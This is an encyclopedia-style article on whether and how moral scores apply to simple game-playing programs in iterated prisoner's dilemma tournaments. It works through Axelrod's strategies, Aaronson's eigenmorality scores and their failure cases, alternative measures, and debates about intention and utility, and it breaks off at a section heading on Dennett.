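# Moral evaluation of programmed agents that lack intentions

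## Repeated games, programmed players and kinds of moral judgement

A programmed agent is a computer program that chooses its moves by a rule, which either a person wrote or the program learned. Since the late 1970s, researchers have had such programs play simple games against one another repeatedly, and each game leaves a record of which program cooperated with which. The moral evaluation of programmed agents concerns what people can justifiably conclude from such records. People usually judge an action largely by what the person meant to do. A few lines of code do not appear to intend anything, so it is unclear which of the usual moral judgements, if any, apply to programs.

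*Eigenmorality*, a 2014 essay by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes a tournament that his former student Tyler Singer-Clark ran among programs. Aaronson asks, given only the sequences of moves, "which players should we judge to have acted morally toward their partners?" Singer-Clark answered by giving each program a numerical score. Aaronson also raises, but for the time being sets aside, the question of whether such a judgement should consider intent or only outcomes. He remarks that we surely should not hold a person to account for sheltering a burglar if that person knew nothing about the burgling.

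### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

The programs in these tournaments play the prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, and neither knows the other's choice beforehand. The political scientist Robert Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, used these payoffs, which have since become the common choice:

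| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 points each | player 0, partner 5 |
| **Player defects** | player 5, partner 0 | 1 point each |

If the partner cooperates, a player gets 5 points for defecting and 3 for cooperating. If the partner defects, the player gets 1 point for defecting and 0 for cooperating. Defecting earns more points either way, so two self-interested players both defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each. Axelrod's definition also requires the reward for mutual cooperation to exceed 2.5, the average of 5 and 0, so that the players cannot escape the dilemma by taking turns exploiting each other.

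The names "cooperate" and "defect" have moral connotations that the payoffs lack, so frequent cooperation doesn't show that players behaved well, even setting intentions aside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* opens with two bank robbers in separate cells, for whom cooperating means keeping quiet about the robbery. Many people would think better of the one who confessed. The entry also gives a story with the same structure in which Bill has a blue cap and Rose a red one. Each prefers the other's colour but would most like to have both caps. Defecting here means keeping one's own cap, which is hardly wrong. Axelrod's everyday examples of cooperation include two firms that both keep their prices high, which benefits the firms at their customers' expense.

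Repeating the game can give players a reason to cooperate, but only if they do not know which round will be the last. If both players know that the game lasts exactly ten rounds, nothing they do in round ten can affect later play, so both defect there. Since round ten is already settled, nothing they do in round nine can affect it, so both defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

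In a repeated game, another round follows each one with probability *p*, which game theorists call the shadow of the future. If a player's partner cooperates until the player defects and then defects for good, a player who always cooperates earns 3 points a round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − *p*). A player who always defects earns 5 points in the first round and 1 point in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperation does at least as well as defection when *p* is 1/2 or more. At *p* = 0.9, the game lasts ten rounds on average, and the expected totals are 30 points for cooperation and 14 for defection.

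### Four strategies

A strategy is a complete rule for what to play after every possible history of the game. Always Cooperate and Always Defect ignore the partner altogether. Tit for Tat cooperates in the first round and from then on repeats the partner's last move. Grudger, which appears in much of the literature as GRIM, cooperates until the partner's first defection and defects in every round after it. (Grudger was the partner in the calculation above.)

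Five rounds between Tit for Tat and Always Defect go like this, with C for cooperate, D for defect and the points in brackets:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | C (0) | D (1) | D (1) | D (1) | D (1) | 4 |
| Always Defect | D (5) | D (1) | D (1) | D (1) | D (1) | 9 |

Tit for Tat loses this match. It can never outscore its partner in a match, because it defects only in response to a defection. Axelrod emphasizes this in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, an article adapted from the book of the same name, and explains that the strategy does well by getting its partners to cooperate. Two copies of Tit for Tat would have scored 15 points each over the same five rounds.

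Grudger would have made the same five moves as Tit for Tat. The two rules differ only when a partner defects once and then goes back to cooperating. Tit for Tat defects once in response and then resumes cooperating, while Grudger never cooperates with that partner again.

If all four strategies play one another for *n* rounds a match, Always Defect scores 7*n* + 8 points in total, Tit for Tat and Grudger score 7*n* − 1 each, and Always Cooperate scores 6*n*. Always Defect comes first however long the matches last, because it earns 5 points a round against Always Cooperate. Without Always Cooperate, it falls behind the other two once matches last at least five rounds. A moral evaluation should measure something other than points, which measure success against a particular set of partners.

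### Axelrod's tournaments

Axelrod wanted to know how to play this game well, so he invited game theorists to send in programs. He received fourteen entries from economists, psychologists, sociologists, political scientists and mathematicians, and ran them against each other and a rule that moved at random. Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto submitted the simplest program, Tit for Tat, and it won. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament, which drew sixty-two entries from six countries, some very elaborate. Rapoport submitted Tit for Tat again, and it won again.

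Tit for Tat did less well in some later tournaments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rerun in the mid-2000s, close to Axelrod's original design, in which it finished fourteenth out of fifty. In another tournament, where each move had a 10% chance of error, it finished sixth out of twenty-one. How well a strategy does depends on the strategies it plays against and on the details of the set-up.

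The vocabulary Axelrod used to explain the success of Tit for Tat has lasted. He credited four properties. Tit for Tat is *nice* because it is never the first to defect, *retaliatory* because it answers a defection with a defection, *forgiving* because it will cooperate again with a partner that has defected against it, and *clear* because other players can work out how it behaves. By these definitions, Grudger is nice and retaliatory but never forgives, and Always Cooperate is nice but never retaliates. Each word is defined in terms of moves, even though it sounds like a description of someone's character. A person could therefore check whether a program is nice without knowing what the program is for.

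Readers easily moved from one sense to the other. Scott Alexander, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks the tournament became famous because people could "round it off to morality": be good to those who help you, punish those who hurt you, and sometimes give a second chance. But he points out that every player in the game has the same power to help or harm every other. No player is too poor or too ill to return a favour, so the tournament doesn't show how to treat people who are.

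Axelrod himself claimed less than that, and his claim bears directly on programs. In the part of his book titled "Cooperation Without Friendship or Foresight", he argues that cooperation requires neither. His case against the need for friendship comes from the trenches of the First World War, where small units faced each other for long stretches and often held their fire as long as the other side did the same. They left each other's ration wagons alone, against their own commanders' orders. These soldiers did have foresight, since they knew that shelling the enemy's supplies would bring shells down on their own. Axelrod's case against the need for foresight comes instead from evolution. Where successful strategies spread and unsuccessful ones die out, cooperation can take hold among players who are not rational and have no idea why their strategy works. This explains how cooperative behaviour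 can arise but leaves open whether it deserves any moral credit.

### What an intention is

Philosophers usually begin with three uses of the word "intention", the division that opens Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A person can intend to finish an article by the end of the month, type with the intention of writing a sentence, and type intentionally rather than by a slip of the hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) sets out the main disagreement over what unites these uses. The orthodox view is that intention is a state of mind that guides and explains what a person does. Many who hold this view add that intending something involves commitment, and so is more than wanting it most. A minority who follow Anscombe deny that there is any separate state behind the action, and hold that to intend something is already to be on the way to doing it. On both views, the agent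 has an aim, and what the agent does makes sense in light of it.

The link between intention and action may be tighter still. The philosopher Donald Davidson held that an action is something an agent does that is "intentional under some description", and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action, many others agree that there is some such link. On Davidson's account, a thing with no intentions would not be acting at all.

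Tit for Tat defects in round two of the match above because it stores only its partner's last move and copies it. Nothing in the program represents the partner's future behaviour or the points. We naturally call the defection a punishment, and Axelrod explains well that prompt punishment works by showing the partner at once that defecting will not benefit them, but the program does not use this reasoning.

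Suppose two copies of Tit for Tat are cooperating and one defects because of an error. The other defects in the next round, the first defects in the round after that, and they continue taking turns defecting, for an average of 2.5 points a round instead of 3. If errors keep occurring, the long-run average falls to 2.25, the same as for two players who choose at random. A player aiming at cooperation would sooner or later let a defection pass, but Tit for Tat cannot, because its rule contains no aim against which the result could count as a failure. In its discussion of programs designed to play the game, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise describes a conditional strategy as "a deterministic algorithm defining a kind of player", not an intention that a player forms.

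This is a fair argument that Tit for Tat has no intentions in the ordinary sense, but it is weaker for other programs. Downing, an entry in Axelrod's tournaments, estimated how responsive its partner had been and based each move on that estimate, which looks at least a little more like having an aim. Aaronson would also object that any aim we find in such players, including scoring points, is our interpretation of their moves.

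### Four judgements that are easy to run together

Calling a player "moral" may express several kinds of judgement. A judgement of outcome is about whether the results were good, and it can apply equally well to things that are not agents, such as the weather. A judgement of conduct is about whether the player did what the situation required or at least allowed. A judgement of character is about the lasting disposition behind the conduct. A judgement of blame is about whether the player is responsible, in the sense of being a proper target for reproach.

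When a person helps to bring about something bad, we usually also blame them, but not always. A host who unknowingly shelters a burglar, for example, is not to blame. The Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* observes that moral evaluation of actions deals mainly with intentional ones, but a drunk driver who injures someone by accident can also deserve blame. In a case adapted from Anscombe, a worker paid to pump water into a house discovers that the water is poisoned and keeps pumping. He neither wants the people inside to die nor aims at their deaths, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still counts him as poisoning them intentionally. So even among human beings, blame does not depend only on what the person was aiming at.

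The four kinds of moral judgement all differ on the same defection by Tit for Tat in round two. Had it cooperated, Always Defect would have received 5 points and Tit for Tat none. Because it defected, they received only 2 points between them. The outcome was therefore worse by total points, and the defection did nothing to reform Always Defect, since nothing can.

The conduct looks easier to defend. Most people would allow a player to refuse to be exploited twice in a row, although anyone who believes in turning the other cheek will disagree. The two sides seem able to argue about this without knowing anything about what goes on inside the program, but much of the philosophical dispute is about whether they really can.

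Judging character requires looking beyond a single move. In that same round, Tit for Tat and Always Defect both defected and scored 1 point each, but Tit for Tat would have cooperated with a cooperative partner, while Always Defect would have defected against anybody. If "good character" means only a disposition to treat others well when they do likewise, Tit for Tat has it and Always Defect does not. Neither program has good character if the term also requires caring about others.

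Blaming Tit for Tat seems entirely out of place, because it could not understand a complaint, offer an excuse or weigh a move before making it. Any blame would have to fall on the person who submitted the program.

It is unclear which of the four judgements a score computed from moves would express. Aaronson starts by defining a moral person as one who cooperates with moral people and refuses to cooperate with immoral ones, which reads like a judgement of character. But the data are a record of conduct, and his worry about the burglar's host is about blame.

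## How a program's moves are turned into a moral score

Because people don't all agree on one moral code, Singer-Clark (2014) defines several measures of morality in *Morality metrics on iterated prisoner's dilemma players* and argues for none of them. The Axelrod library, a Python package that runs tournaments between programs, can now compute these measures. Its documentation page *Calculate Morality Metrics* applies them to a tournament between Always Cooperate, Always Defect, Tit for Tat and Grudger, in which each pair plays ten matches of 200 rounds.

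### Counting cooperative moves

The simplest measure is the cooperation rate, the number of rounds in which a player cooperated (C) divided by the total number of rounds it played (TT):

CR = C / TT

A program's score is the share of rounds in which it cooperates, so Always Cooperate scores 1 and Always Defect scores 0. In one set of matches, Tit for Tat cooperates in all 200 rounds with Always Cooperate and all 200 with Grudger, but only in the first round with Always Defect. It therefore cooperates in 401 of 600 rounds and scores 0.67. Grudger makes the same moves against these partners and gets the same score. This seems harsh on Tit for Tat, which loses about a third of the possible score for defecting against a program that would otherwise exploit it.

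The good-partner rating avoids this by comparing each player with its partner. It is the share of matches in which a player cooperated at least as often as its partner did. Always Cooperate, Tit for Tat and Grudger all score 1, and Always Defect scores 0. The standard is low, though. Two copies of Always Defect would each count as a good partner, since neither cooperated less than the other. Tit for Tat cooperates first and then copies each of its partner's moves except the last, so it always cooperates at least as often as its partner. Because it gets a perfect rating whoever it plays, the rating is a weak test of whether it behaves well.

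Both measures count cooperation the same way regardless of what the partner is like, so cooperating with Always Defect counts as much as cooperating with Tit for Tat. Aaronson, by contrast, defines a moral person as someone who cooperates with moral people and refuses to cooperate with immoral ones.

### Passing credit around

That definition is circular. To tell whether a player is moral, we must know which of its partners are moral, and that depends on whether their partners are moral, including the player we started with.

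Aaronson borrowed his solution to the circularity from web search. Jon Kleinberg's CLEVER project at IBM, and later Google's PageRank, ranked web pages by the links between them. In PageRank, a page is important if other important pages link to it, which is just as circular. The solution is to start every page with equal credit, then repeatedly pass credit along the links until each page's share stops changing.

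The same procedure works on a tournament. Its input is the cooperation matrix M, a table whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the fraction of rounds in which player *i* cooperated with player *j*. Every player starts with one credit. At each pass, a player's new credit is the sum, over all partners, of its cooperation with that partner multiplied by the partner's current credit. Cooperating with a player who has a lot of credit therefore earns a lot, and cooperating with a player who has none earns nothing. Credit goes to the player who cooperates, so being treated well by everybody earns nothing either. (On the web it is the other way round, and a link benefits the page at the receiving end.)

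After enough passes, the credits usually settle into fixed proportions, and each further pass only multiplies them all by the same number. If *v* is the list of credits and λ is that number, then

M*v* = λ*v*

Mathematicians call a list with this property an eigenvector of M. A matrix can have several, each with its own λ, and the starting credits are usually a mixture of them. Each pass multiplies every part of the mixture by its own λ, so the part with the largest λ, called the leading eigenvector, eventually outweighs the others. Its entries are the players' moral scores. Only the proportions matter, so the library scales the scores so that their squares add up to 1.

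Aaronson and Singer-Clark disagreed with nobody in particular about the mathematics, but they had to decide what range the entries of M should cover, and this turned out to be a moral question. Aaronson's example is a woman who knowingly marries an unrepentant armed robber when she had other options. Some people would praise her for loving him anyway, and others would blame her for rewarding what he does. The two men defined a score for each opinion:

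- *Eigenjesus* uses M as it stands, with entries from 0 to 1. Extra cooperation can earn nothing, but it never costs anything.
- *Eigenmoses* uses 2M − 1, which turns full cooperation into 1, cooperation half the time into 0 and constant defection into −1. Players can now have negative credit. Cooperating with such a player loses credit, and defecting against it gains credit.

### The four players worked through

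The library's cooperation matrix, which also includes each program's play against a copy of itself, looks like this:

| Cooperation with: | Always Cooperate | Always Defect | Tit for Tat | Grudger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always Cooperate** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Always Defect** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Tit for Tat** | 1 | 0.005 | 1 | 1 |
| **Grudger** | 1 | 0.005 | 1 | 1 |

The 0.005 is the single cooperative move in 200 with which Tit for Tat and Grudger open against Always Defect.

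Under Eigenjesus, Always Defect has no credit after the first pass because it never cooperates, and from then on cooperating with it is worth nothing. The other three players cooperate fully with one another, so they end up with equal credit. The squares of the scores must add up to 1, so these three each score 1/√3, or about 0.58, and Always Defect scores 0. Always Cooperate scores no higher than the other two because all its extra cooperation went to Always Defect.

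For eigenmoses, it helps to round 0.005 down to 0, which keeps the numbers whole. The credits then develop as follows:

| Pass | Always Cooperate | Always Defect | Tit for Tat | Grudger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | −4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | −4 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 24 | −24 | 32 | 32 |
| 4 | 64 | −64 | 112 | 112 |
| 5 | 224 | −224 | 352 | 352 |
| 6 | 704 | −704 | 1,152 | 1,152 |
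| Scaled | 0.37 | −0.37 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The last row matches the figures in the Axelrod library's documentation. Always Cooperate leads after the first pass because Always Defect still has its starting credit, and defecting against it counts as a wrong. By the second pass, Always Defect has negative credit, and the ranking reverses.

Always Cooperate's final score is lower than Tit for Tat's only because it loses 0.37 for being kind to Always Defect, while Tit for Tat gains 0.37 for punishing it. Always Cooperate gets 0.37 from its own copy, −0.37 from Always Defect, and 0.60 each from Tit for Tat and Grudger, for a total of 1.20. From the same four programs, Tit for Tat gets 0.37, 0.37, 0.60 and 0.60, for a total of 1.94. Dividing each total by λ, which is about 3.23, gives back their final scores of 0.37 and 0.60.

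Ranking the programs by success in the game gives another order, the reverse of the ranking by cooperation rate. The results in the Axelrod library's *Summarising tournament results* put Always Defect first and Always Cooperate last.

### The larger tournament

Singer-Clark's own tournament had a more varied field, including a program that moved at random, several variations on Tit for Tat, and Tit for Two Tats, which defects only after two defections in a row. Aaronson reports that on eigenjesus, Always Cooperate came top and Always Defect bottom, with Tit for Tat somewhere in the middle and its more generous variants higher up. On eigenmoses, Tit for Two Tats came top, Tit for Tat sixth, Always Cooperate below the median, and Always Defect last again.

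Aaronson thinks these results agree pretty well with intuition, and they do, but some of the agreement was inevitable. Eigenjesus uses no negative numbers, so no player can score higher than one that always cooperates or lower than one that never does. The eigenmoses ranking is better evidence, because the mathematics did not guarantee that Always Defect would come last. The success of Tit for Two Tats also makes sense. A partner that defects occasionally but mostly behaves well has a positive score, so retaliating against every defection lowers a program's own score. Tit for Two Tats retaliates less often and avoids much of that loss. Its only disadvantage against Always Defect is one extra cooperative move per match.

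We should be cautious about either ranking because the programs could not see how their partners treated anyone else. If a partner is always nice to one program and horrible to all the others, eigenmoses rewards that program for defecting, even though it could not have learned about the partner's other behavior from their match. Both scores also reward a program for being kind to a partner that mistreats it, provided the partner is good to everyone else. Aaronson doubts that anyone has a duty to grovel to a person who mistreats them just because that person is good to others.

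### The 98% and the 2%

Aaronson describes the worst failure himself. Suppose that 98% of the players are always nice to each other and always cruel to the remaining 2%, whom they recognize by some trivial feature such as a long nose. The 2% are nice to each other and cruel in return. Both scores rate the majority as almost perfectly good and the minority as almost perfectly evil.

Consider a society of 100 with a majority of 98 and a minority of 2. Under eigenmoses, each member of the majority gains 98 credits on the first pass for being nice to its own group and loses 2 for being cruel to the minority, which leaves 96. Each member of the minority gains 2 and loses 98, which leaves −96. Later passes change only the scale of these scores. Under eigenjesus, each pass multiplies the majority's credits by 98 and the minority's by 2. After three passes, a member of the majority has 941,192 credits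 and a member of the minority has 8. The minority's share shrinks towards zero, the score Always Defect got in the four-player example.

The two groups follow the same policy and differ only in size. Each is kind to its own members and cruel to outsiders.

One commenter on Aaronson's essay defended the verdict by saying that Gandhi or the Dalai Lama would tell a persecuted minority not to answer cruelty with cruelty. That might justify a low score for the persecuted 2%, but it can't justify a high score for the other 98%.

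The eigenmoses equation above can divide the players into two camps, but it does not determine which camp is good. If a list of scores *v* satisfies the equation, so does −*v*, the same list with every sign reversed, because multiplying both sides by −1 leaves the equation true. In the four-player tournament, −0.37, 0.37, −0.60 and −0.60 solve it just as well as the published scores. Under the reversed scores, Always Defect is the only good player, and it earns its good score by refusing to cooperate with three bad players. If we go by the totals, this fits Aaronson's definition of a moral person as well as the published scores do. In the society of 100, the reversed solution makes the 2% good and the 98% evil.

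The starting credits determine which group is scored as good. If everyone starts with one credit, the first pass amounts to a vote, so the equal start decides the outcome in favor of the majority, by 98 to 2. If a single member of the minority held all the credit at the start, the first pass would give every member of the minority +1 and every member of the majority −1, and the minority would stay good from then on. If the two groups had 50 members each and everyone started with equal credit, the credits would cancel to zero and nobody would have a score.

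Another commenter made the same point without mathematics by defining a "Foovian" as a person who cooperates with Foovians and refuses to cooperate with non-Foovians. This definition has exactly the same form as Aaronson's, and any sufficiently loyal tribe satisfies it. Aaronson agrees that there is more than one group to find. When asked what the other eigenvectors of the matrix mean, he said that they identify further clusters of players, and that the first two eigenvectors together would identify the persecuted 2%.

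Eigenmoses can also fail to produce a stable result, even for two programs that most people would find easy to judge. Suppose one program cooperates with everyone, and the other cooperates with copies of itself but always defects against others. Their credits start at 1 and 1, then go to 2 and 0, 2 and −2, 0 and −4, and −4 and −4. After four more passes both are positive again, and the cycle never ends. The exploiter is bad because it mistreats the kind program, which makes the kind program bad for helping an exploiter, which makes the exploiter good for opposing it, and so on.

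### Who defected first

In the comments on Aaronson's essay, the computer scientist Luca Trevisan compared an oppressed minority with a crime syndicate. Members of each group are nice to one another and hostile to outsiders, and outsiders are hostile to them. If the only input is a table of who is nice to whom, no formula can tell the two groups apart. Trevisan thinks the missing information is mostly about time. If a man gropes a woman and she punches him, neither has been nice to the other, but Trevisan argues that they don't deserve the same score because the man started it.

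A match between two programs shows how completely the order of moves disappears. Let Tit for Tat play a version of itself that opens with a defection and then copies its partner in the same way:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | C | D | C | D | C | D |
| Version that opens with D | D | C | D | C | D | C |

Each of the two programs cooperates in three of the six rounds. Both therefore get an entry of 0.5 in the cooperation matrix, which eigenmoses converts to 0, the same value it would use if they had never played each other. But one of them defected first, and without that defection both would have cooperated in every round.

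### Scoring a strategy without its opponents

Molnar, Hammond and Fu (2023), in *Reactive means in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, also criticize the eigenvector scores for ignoring who defected first. They add that the scores make no allowance for errors in play and are hard to extend to games in which neither move is clearly the kind one. Their most serious objection is that a player's score depends on its opponents. For example, if we removed Always Defect from the four-player tournament, Always Cooperate and Tit for Tat would then have the same eigenmoses score.

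Their alternative covers reactive strategies, which after the opening move respond only to the partner's last move. Two numbers describe such a strategy in the long run: *p*C, the probability that it cooperates after its partner cooperated, and *p*D, the probability that it cooperates after its partner defected. Instead of running a tournament, Molnar and colleagues calculate how the strategy would behave on average against every possible reactive strategy, with all of them equally likely. They do this for four measures, in which a prime marks the partner's value:

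| Measure | What it measures | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Niceness, *n* | Once both have cooperated in the same round, the probability that the partner defects first | *p*C(1 − *p*C′) / (1 − *p*C *p*C′) |
| Cooperation rate, *c* | How often the player cooperates in the long run | (*p*D + *r* *p*D′) / (1 − *r* *r*′) |
| Responsiveness, *r* | How much better the player treats cooperators than defectors | *p*C − *p*D |
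| Reciprocity, *t* | How often the player's move matches the partner's previous move | *p*C *c*′ + (1 − *p*D)(1 − *c*′) |

Four extreme strategies show how much these measures differ. One strategy, called the Bully, does the opposite of Tit for Tat, defecting against partners who cooperate and cooperating with partners who defect.

| | Niceness | Cooperation rate | Responsiveness | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
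| Always Cooperate | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Always Defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Tit for Tat | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Bully | 0 | 1/2 | −1 | 0 |

Tit for Tat scores no higher on cooperation rate than the Bully, which defects against programs that cooperate and cooperates with those that defect. Responsiveness and reciprocity rate Always Cooperate no higher than Always Defect. Niceness ranks Tit for Tat above the Bully and Always Cooperate above Always Defect, as most people would expect. It also takes some account of who defects first, but it can't distinguish Always Cooperate from Tit for Tat.

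Molnar and colleagues also compared each measure with success in the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the correlation with points was −0.99 for cooperation rate and −0.72 for niceness, so strategies that scored high on these measures tended to earn much less. The correlation was −0.07 for responsiveness and reciprocity. They repeated the comparison for the snowdrift game, in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. (Two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift, and each would rather the other dug, but would rather dig alone than stay stuck.) In that game, the correlations were −0.81 for cooperation rate, −0.88 for niceness, and −0.51 for responsiveness and reciprocity. They describe responsiveness and reciprocity as only weakly related to success, which is true of the prisoner's dilemma but understates the relationship in the snowdrift game.

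They conclude that a player can be almost perfectly just, meaning that it treats others as they treat it, and still win against around half of all reactive strategies. This goes too far if winning means outscoring the partner, because Tit for Tat reciprocates perfectly and never outscores anybody. A correlation near zero means that reciprocating has little overall connection with a strategy's average points, which is still an interesting result.

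The new measures still depend partly on the choice of opponents. Instead of using the particular opponents in a tournament, they assume that every reactive strategy is equally common. Molnar and colleagues suggest trying other distributions, which would generally change the averages. The method also leaves out Grudger, which has to remember more than its partner's last move.

### Aaronson's repair

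Aaronson accepted Trevisan's criticism and proposed a new definition, under which a moral agent never defects first, except against partners that it has "good reason to believe are immoral". The definition still uses the word "immoral", so linear algebra would again have to handle the circularity. He points out that the new definition adds time and knowledge.

The new definition depends largely on the order of moves. Every program that never defects first, which Axelrod calls "nice", meets it automatically, whatever the program may or may not believe. Tit for Tat, Grudger and Always Cooperate all qualify. Aaronson expects that a score based on this definition would rank Tit for Tat as very moral. In the match above, Tit for Tat would be blameless and its partner would need a justification, as would the 98% if they were the first to be cruel.

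Timing alone is not enough to assign blame. Both players move simultaneously in the first round, so members of two hostile groups who recognize each other on sight could both defect from the start. Neither would then be the first offender, and the moral judgment would depend on whether either had good reason to think the other immoral.

Aaronson wants a knowledge requirement because shunning someone only for their looks reflects badly on you, even if the person turns out to be awful. Someone else might shun the same person after seeing them cheat a neighbour. Both would make the same move against the same partner, but a fair score would have to treat them differently because their reasons differ. The original scores did not require information about those reasons.

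For a program, we could try to interpret "good reason to believe" without mentioning a mind. We might say that a program has good reason to think a partner immoral if its memory contains a record of the partner's bad behaviour and that record led it to defect. The second condition is needed because a program might store the record, never consult it, and defect because of the long nose. For a short program, someone could check what led it to defect by reading the code. But a state that represents how things are, and that guides and explains what the agent does, is much of what philosophers mean by a belief and not far from what they mean by an intention. Aaronson set aside the question of intent to get the scoring started, but much of it returns when he tries to make the scores fair.

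The repaired version is also harder to compute. A commenter noted that the original scores need one matrix for the whole tournament, while the repaired version needs one for every player at every moment, to represent what that player knew at the time about how everyone had treated everyone else. It is not obvious how to combine these matrices into a single set of scores. The commenter also raised the problem that a player who knows nothing about a new partner could justify any treatment by some prior belief, unless we add a rule that everyone counts as moral until there is evidence otherwise. Aaronson leaves other details open, including when a player should forgive a partner who has reformed, and whether players have a duty to defect against a known wrongdoer or only permission to do so.

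### Choosing a measure is a moral judgement

Every one of these details is a moral question, and Aaronson admits that no score can settle them, because choosing a measure "is itself a moral judgment". He found the same argument in Rebecca Newberger Goldstein's novelistic book *Plato at the Googleplex*, where a Google programmer tells Plato that PageRank has solved the problem of justice, because a computer could collect everybody's moral judgements and give the most weight to the people whose judgement others trust. Plato gets him to see that choosing between variants of PageRank already involves moral choices.

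There are many possible ways to score a program morally. Another of Aaronson's commenters suggested scoring a program by its effect on the total amount of cooperation, and Singer-Clark worked out a test, which is to run the tournament with and without the program and compare the results. Aaronson objected that such a score might rate a terrorist highly if the attack made millions of people kinder to their families. *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) builds moral theories into the rewards of learning programs, rewarding some for good consequences and others for following a norm, and compares how the different types behave in repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma. *A morality evolutionary game theory can model* (2026) argues that when players come to cooperate in game-theoretic models of how norms arise, the modeller often decides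 whether to call the result morality, trust or a social contract.

When a reader complained that Singer-Clark's scores had more to do with political shrewdness than with morality, he replied that he wasn't claiming they were the best available, only that some people could accept them as moral standards. He thinks they are useful because they are explicit. If a formula gives a terrible answer, we can find the step that produced it, and then change either the formula or our minds. In the 98% case, for example, a few lines of arithmetic are enough to find the fault.

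Aaronson defends the scores by comparing them with Google's rankings. Google's engineers needed a prior idea of importance to design and test the rankings, so the rankings can't be the ultimate standard of importance, but they are still useful. He makes a similarly limited claim for an improved moral score. He believes that in a tournament where players can learn how others behave, a formula that considers who started a conflict and who forgave could pick out the players most of us would call moral. This seems plausible for cases on which most of us agree. But people disagree about Always Cooperate. Those who think kindness to an exploiter is a virtue will want it at the top, while those who think it encourages exploitation will want it lower.

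## The view that a program's aims are an interpretation of its behaviour

Aaronson anticipates a complaint about Singer-Clark's scores. Nobody told the players that they would be graded on morality, and as far as they knew, they were just trying to maximise their own utility, which in the tournament means points. Grading them on something else seems unfair, like marking a maths exam for handwriting. Aaronson replies that the players didn't know they were maximising utility either. His argument has four steps:

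1. The players are bots, which do whatever their code tells them to do.
2. They therefore did not know that they were maximising utility, just as they did not know that anyone would grade them on morality.
3. So utility, like morality, is in some sense "merely an interpretation" that we place on the bare sequence of moves.
4. Nothing stops us from placing a different interpretation on the same moves, including a moral one.

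This answers the complaint, which relies on the players having had some other aim. If they had no aim, the grading can't have been unfair to them. But the argument shows only that the two descriptions are on a par, not that either is true. Someone who thinks Tit for Tat isn't trying to do anything can accept all four steps and reject both descriptions.

Step 3 also needs more support than step 2 provides. A heart has no awareness, but its function is to pump blood whether or not anybody sees it that way. There is a similar basis for saying that the programs in Axelrod's tournaments aim to score points, because the entrants wrote them to do that, and nobody wrote one to do well on eigenmoses. Aaronson could reply that scoring points was the entrants' aim, and that a program doesn't acquire an aim just because its author had one.

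### When an interpretation gets the moves wrong

People can interpret a program's aims however they like, but only some interpretations fit its moves. Tit for Tat's moves, for example, don't fit the claim that it maximises its own points. Against Always Cooperate, it could earn 5 points a round by defecting, but it cooperates every time and earns 3. Over 200 rounds, it collects 600 points out of a possible 1,000.

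A defender of the claim could say that Tit for Tat wants points but believes its partner would retaliate. That belief would be reasonable, since Always Cooperate, Tit for Tat and Grudger all behave identically toward a partner that never defects.

A partner that moves at random makes a better test. It cooperates half the time, whatever the other player does. A player that always defects against it earns 5 points or 1 with equal probability, an average of 3 a round. Tit for Tat copies the partner's last move, which has no connection with its next one, so all four combinations of moves are equally likely and Tit for Tat averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25. A player that wanted points and kept track of its partner would soon notice that defecting didn't change the partner's behaviour, and would stop cooperating. Tit for Tat keeps cooperating in about half the rounds, however long the match lasts.

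A moral interpretation can fail in the same way. Suppose we say that Tit for Tat aims to cooperate with good players and refuse bad ones. Yet it would cooperate throughout with a program that was nice to it and cruel to everyone else. The description "it does to its partner what its partner last did to it" is accurate for every move after the first.

### What economists mean by utility

Many economists would object to equating utility with points. In the theory of revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938, a person who chooses an apple when they could have had a pear reveals a preference for the apple. If the person's choices are consistent (they don't choose the pear over the apple the next day, for example), an economist can give each option a number so that the person always picks the available option with the highest number. Those numbers are the person's utilities.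 "Maximising utility" then means little more than choosing consistently, so people can do it without having heard of utility.

On this reading, Aaronson is right that utility is an interpretation of the moves, and it is one for people as much as for bots. But such an interpretation is very easy to come by. Take any program that follows a fixed rule, let *h* be the history of the game so far and *m* a possible next move, and define

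*u*(*h*, *m*) = 1 if the rule says to play *m* after *h*, and 0 otherwise

Every program perfectly maximises a utility function that rewards whatever moves it makes. This is true of Tit for Tat, Always Defect, and a program that cooperates only in prime-numbered rounds. Any sequence of moves would fit this description, so we learn nothing from it about what a program aims at.

This also counts against the original complaint. Tit for Tat was not maximising points, so it was maximising utility only if "utility" means whatever numbers fit its moves. In that sense, maximising utility just means that the program followed its rule, which is compatible with giving it a moral score.

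Mentalists hold instead that a preference is a state of mind that causes and explains choices. They point out that choices reveal preferences only if we also know what the person believes. A traveller who takes a stranger's suitcase because she thinks it is hers doesn't prefer the stranger's clothes to her own. Two guests may both leave the last slice of cake, one because he dislikes cake and the other because she is being polite.

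The important question for a mentalist is whether anything inside a program ranks the outcomes. Nothing in Tit for Tat does, but another program might calculate the expected points from each move and play the move with the higher figure. Anyone could find that ranking by reading the code, so it would be misleading to say that we had imposed it on the moves. Aaronson's third step therefore suits some programs better than others.

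### Dennett's intentional stance

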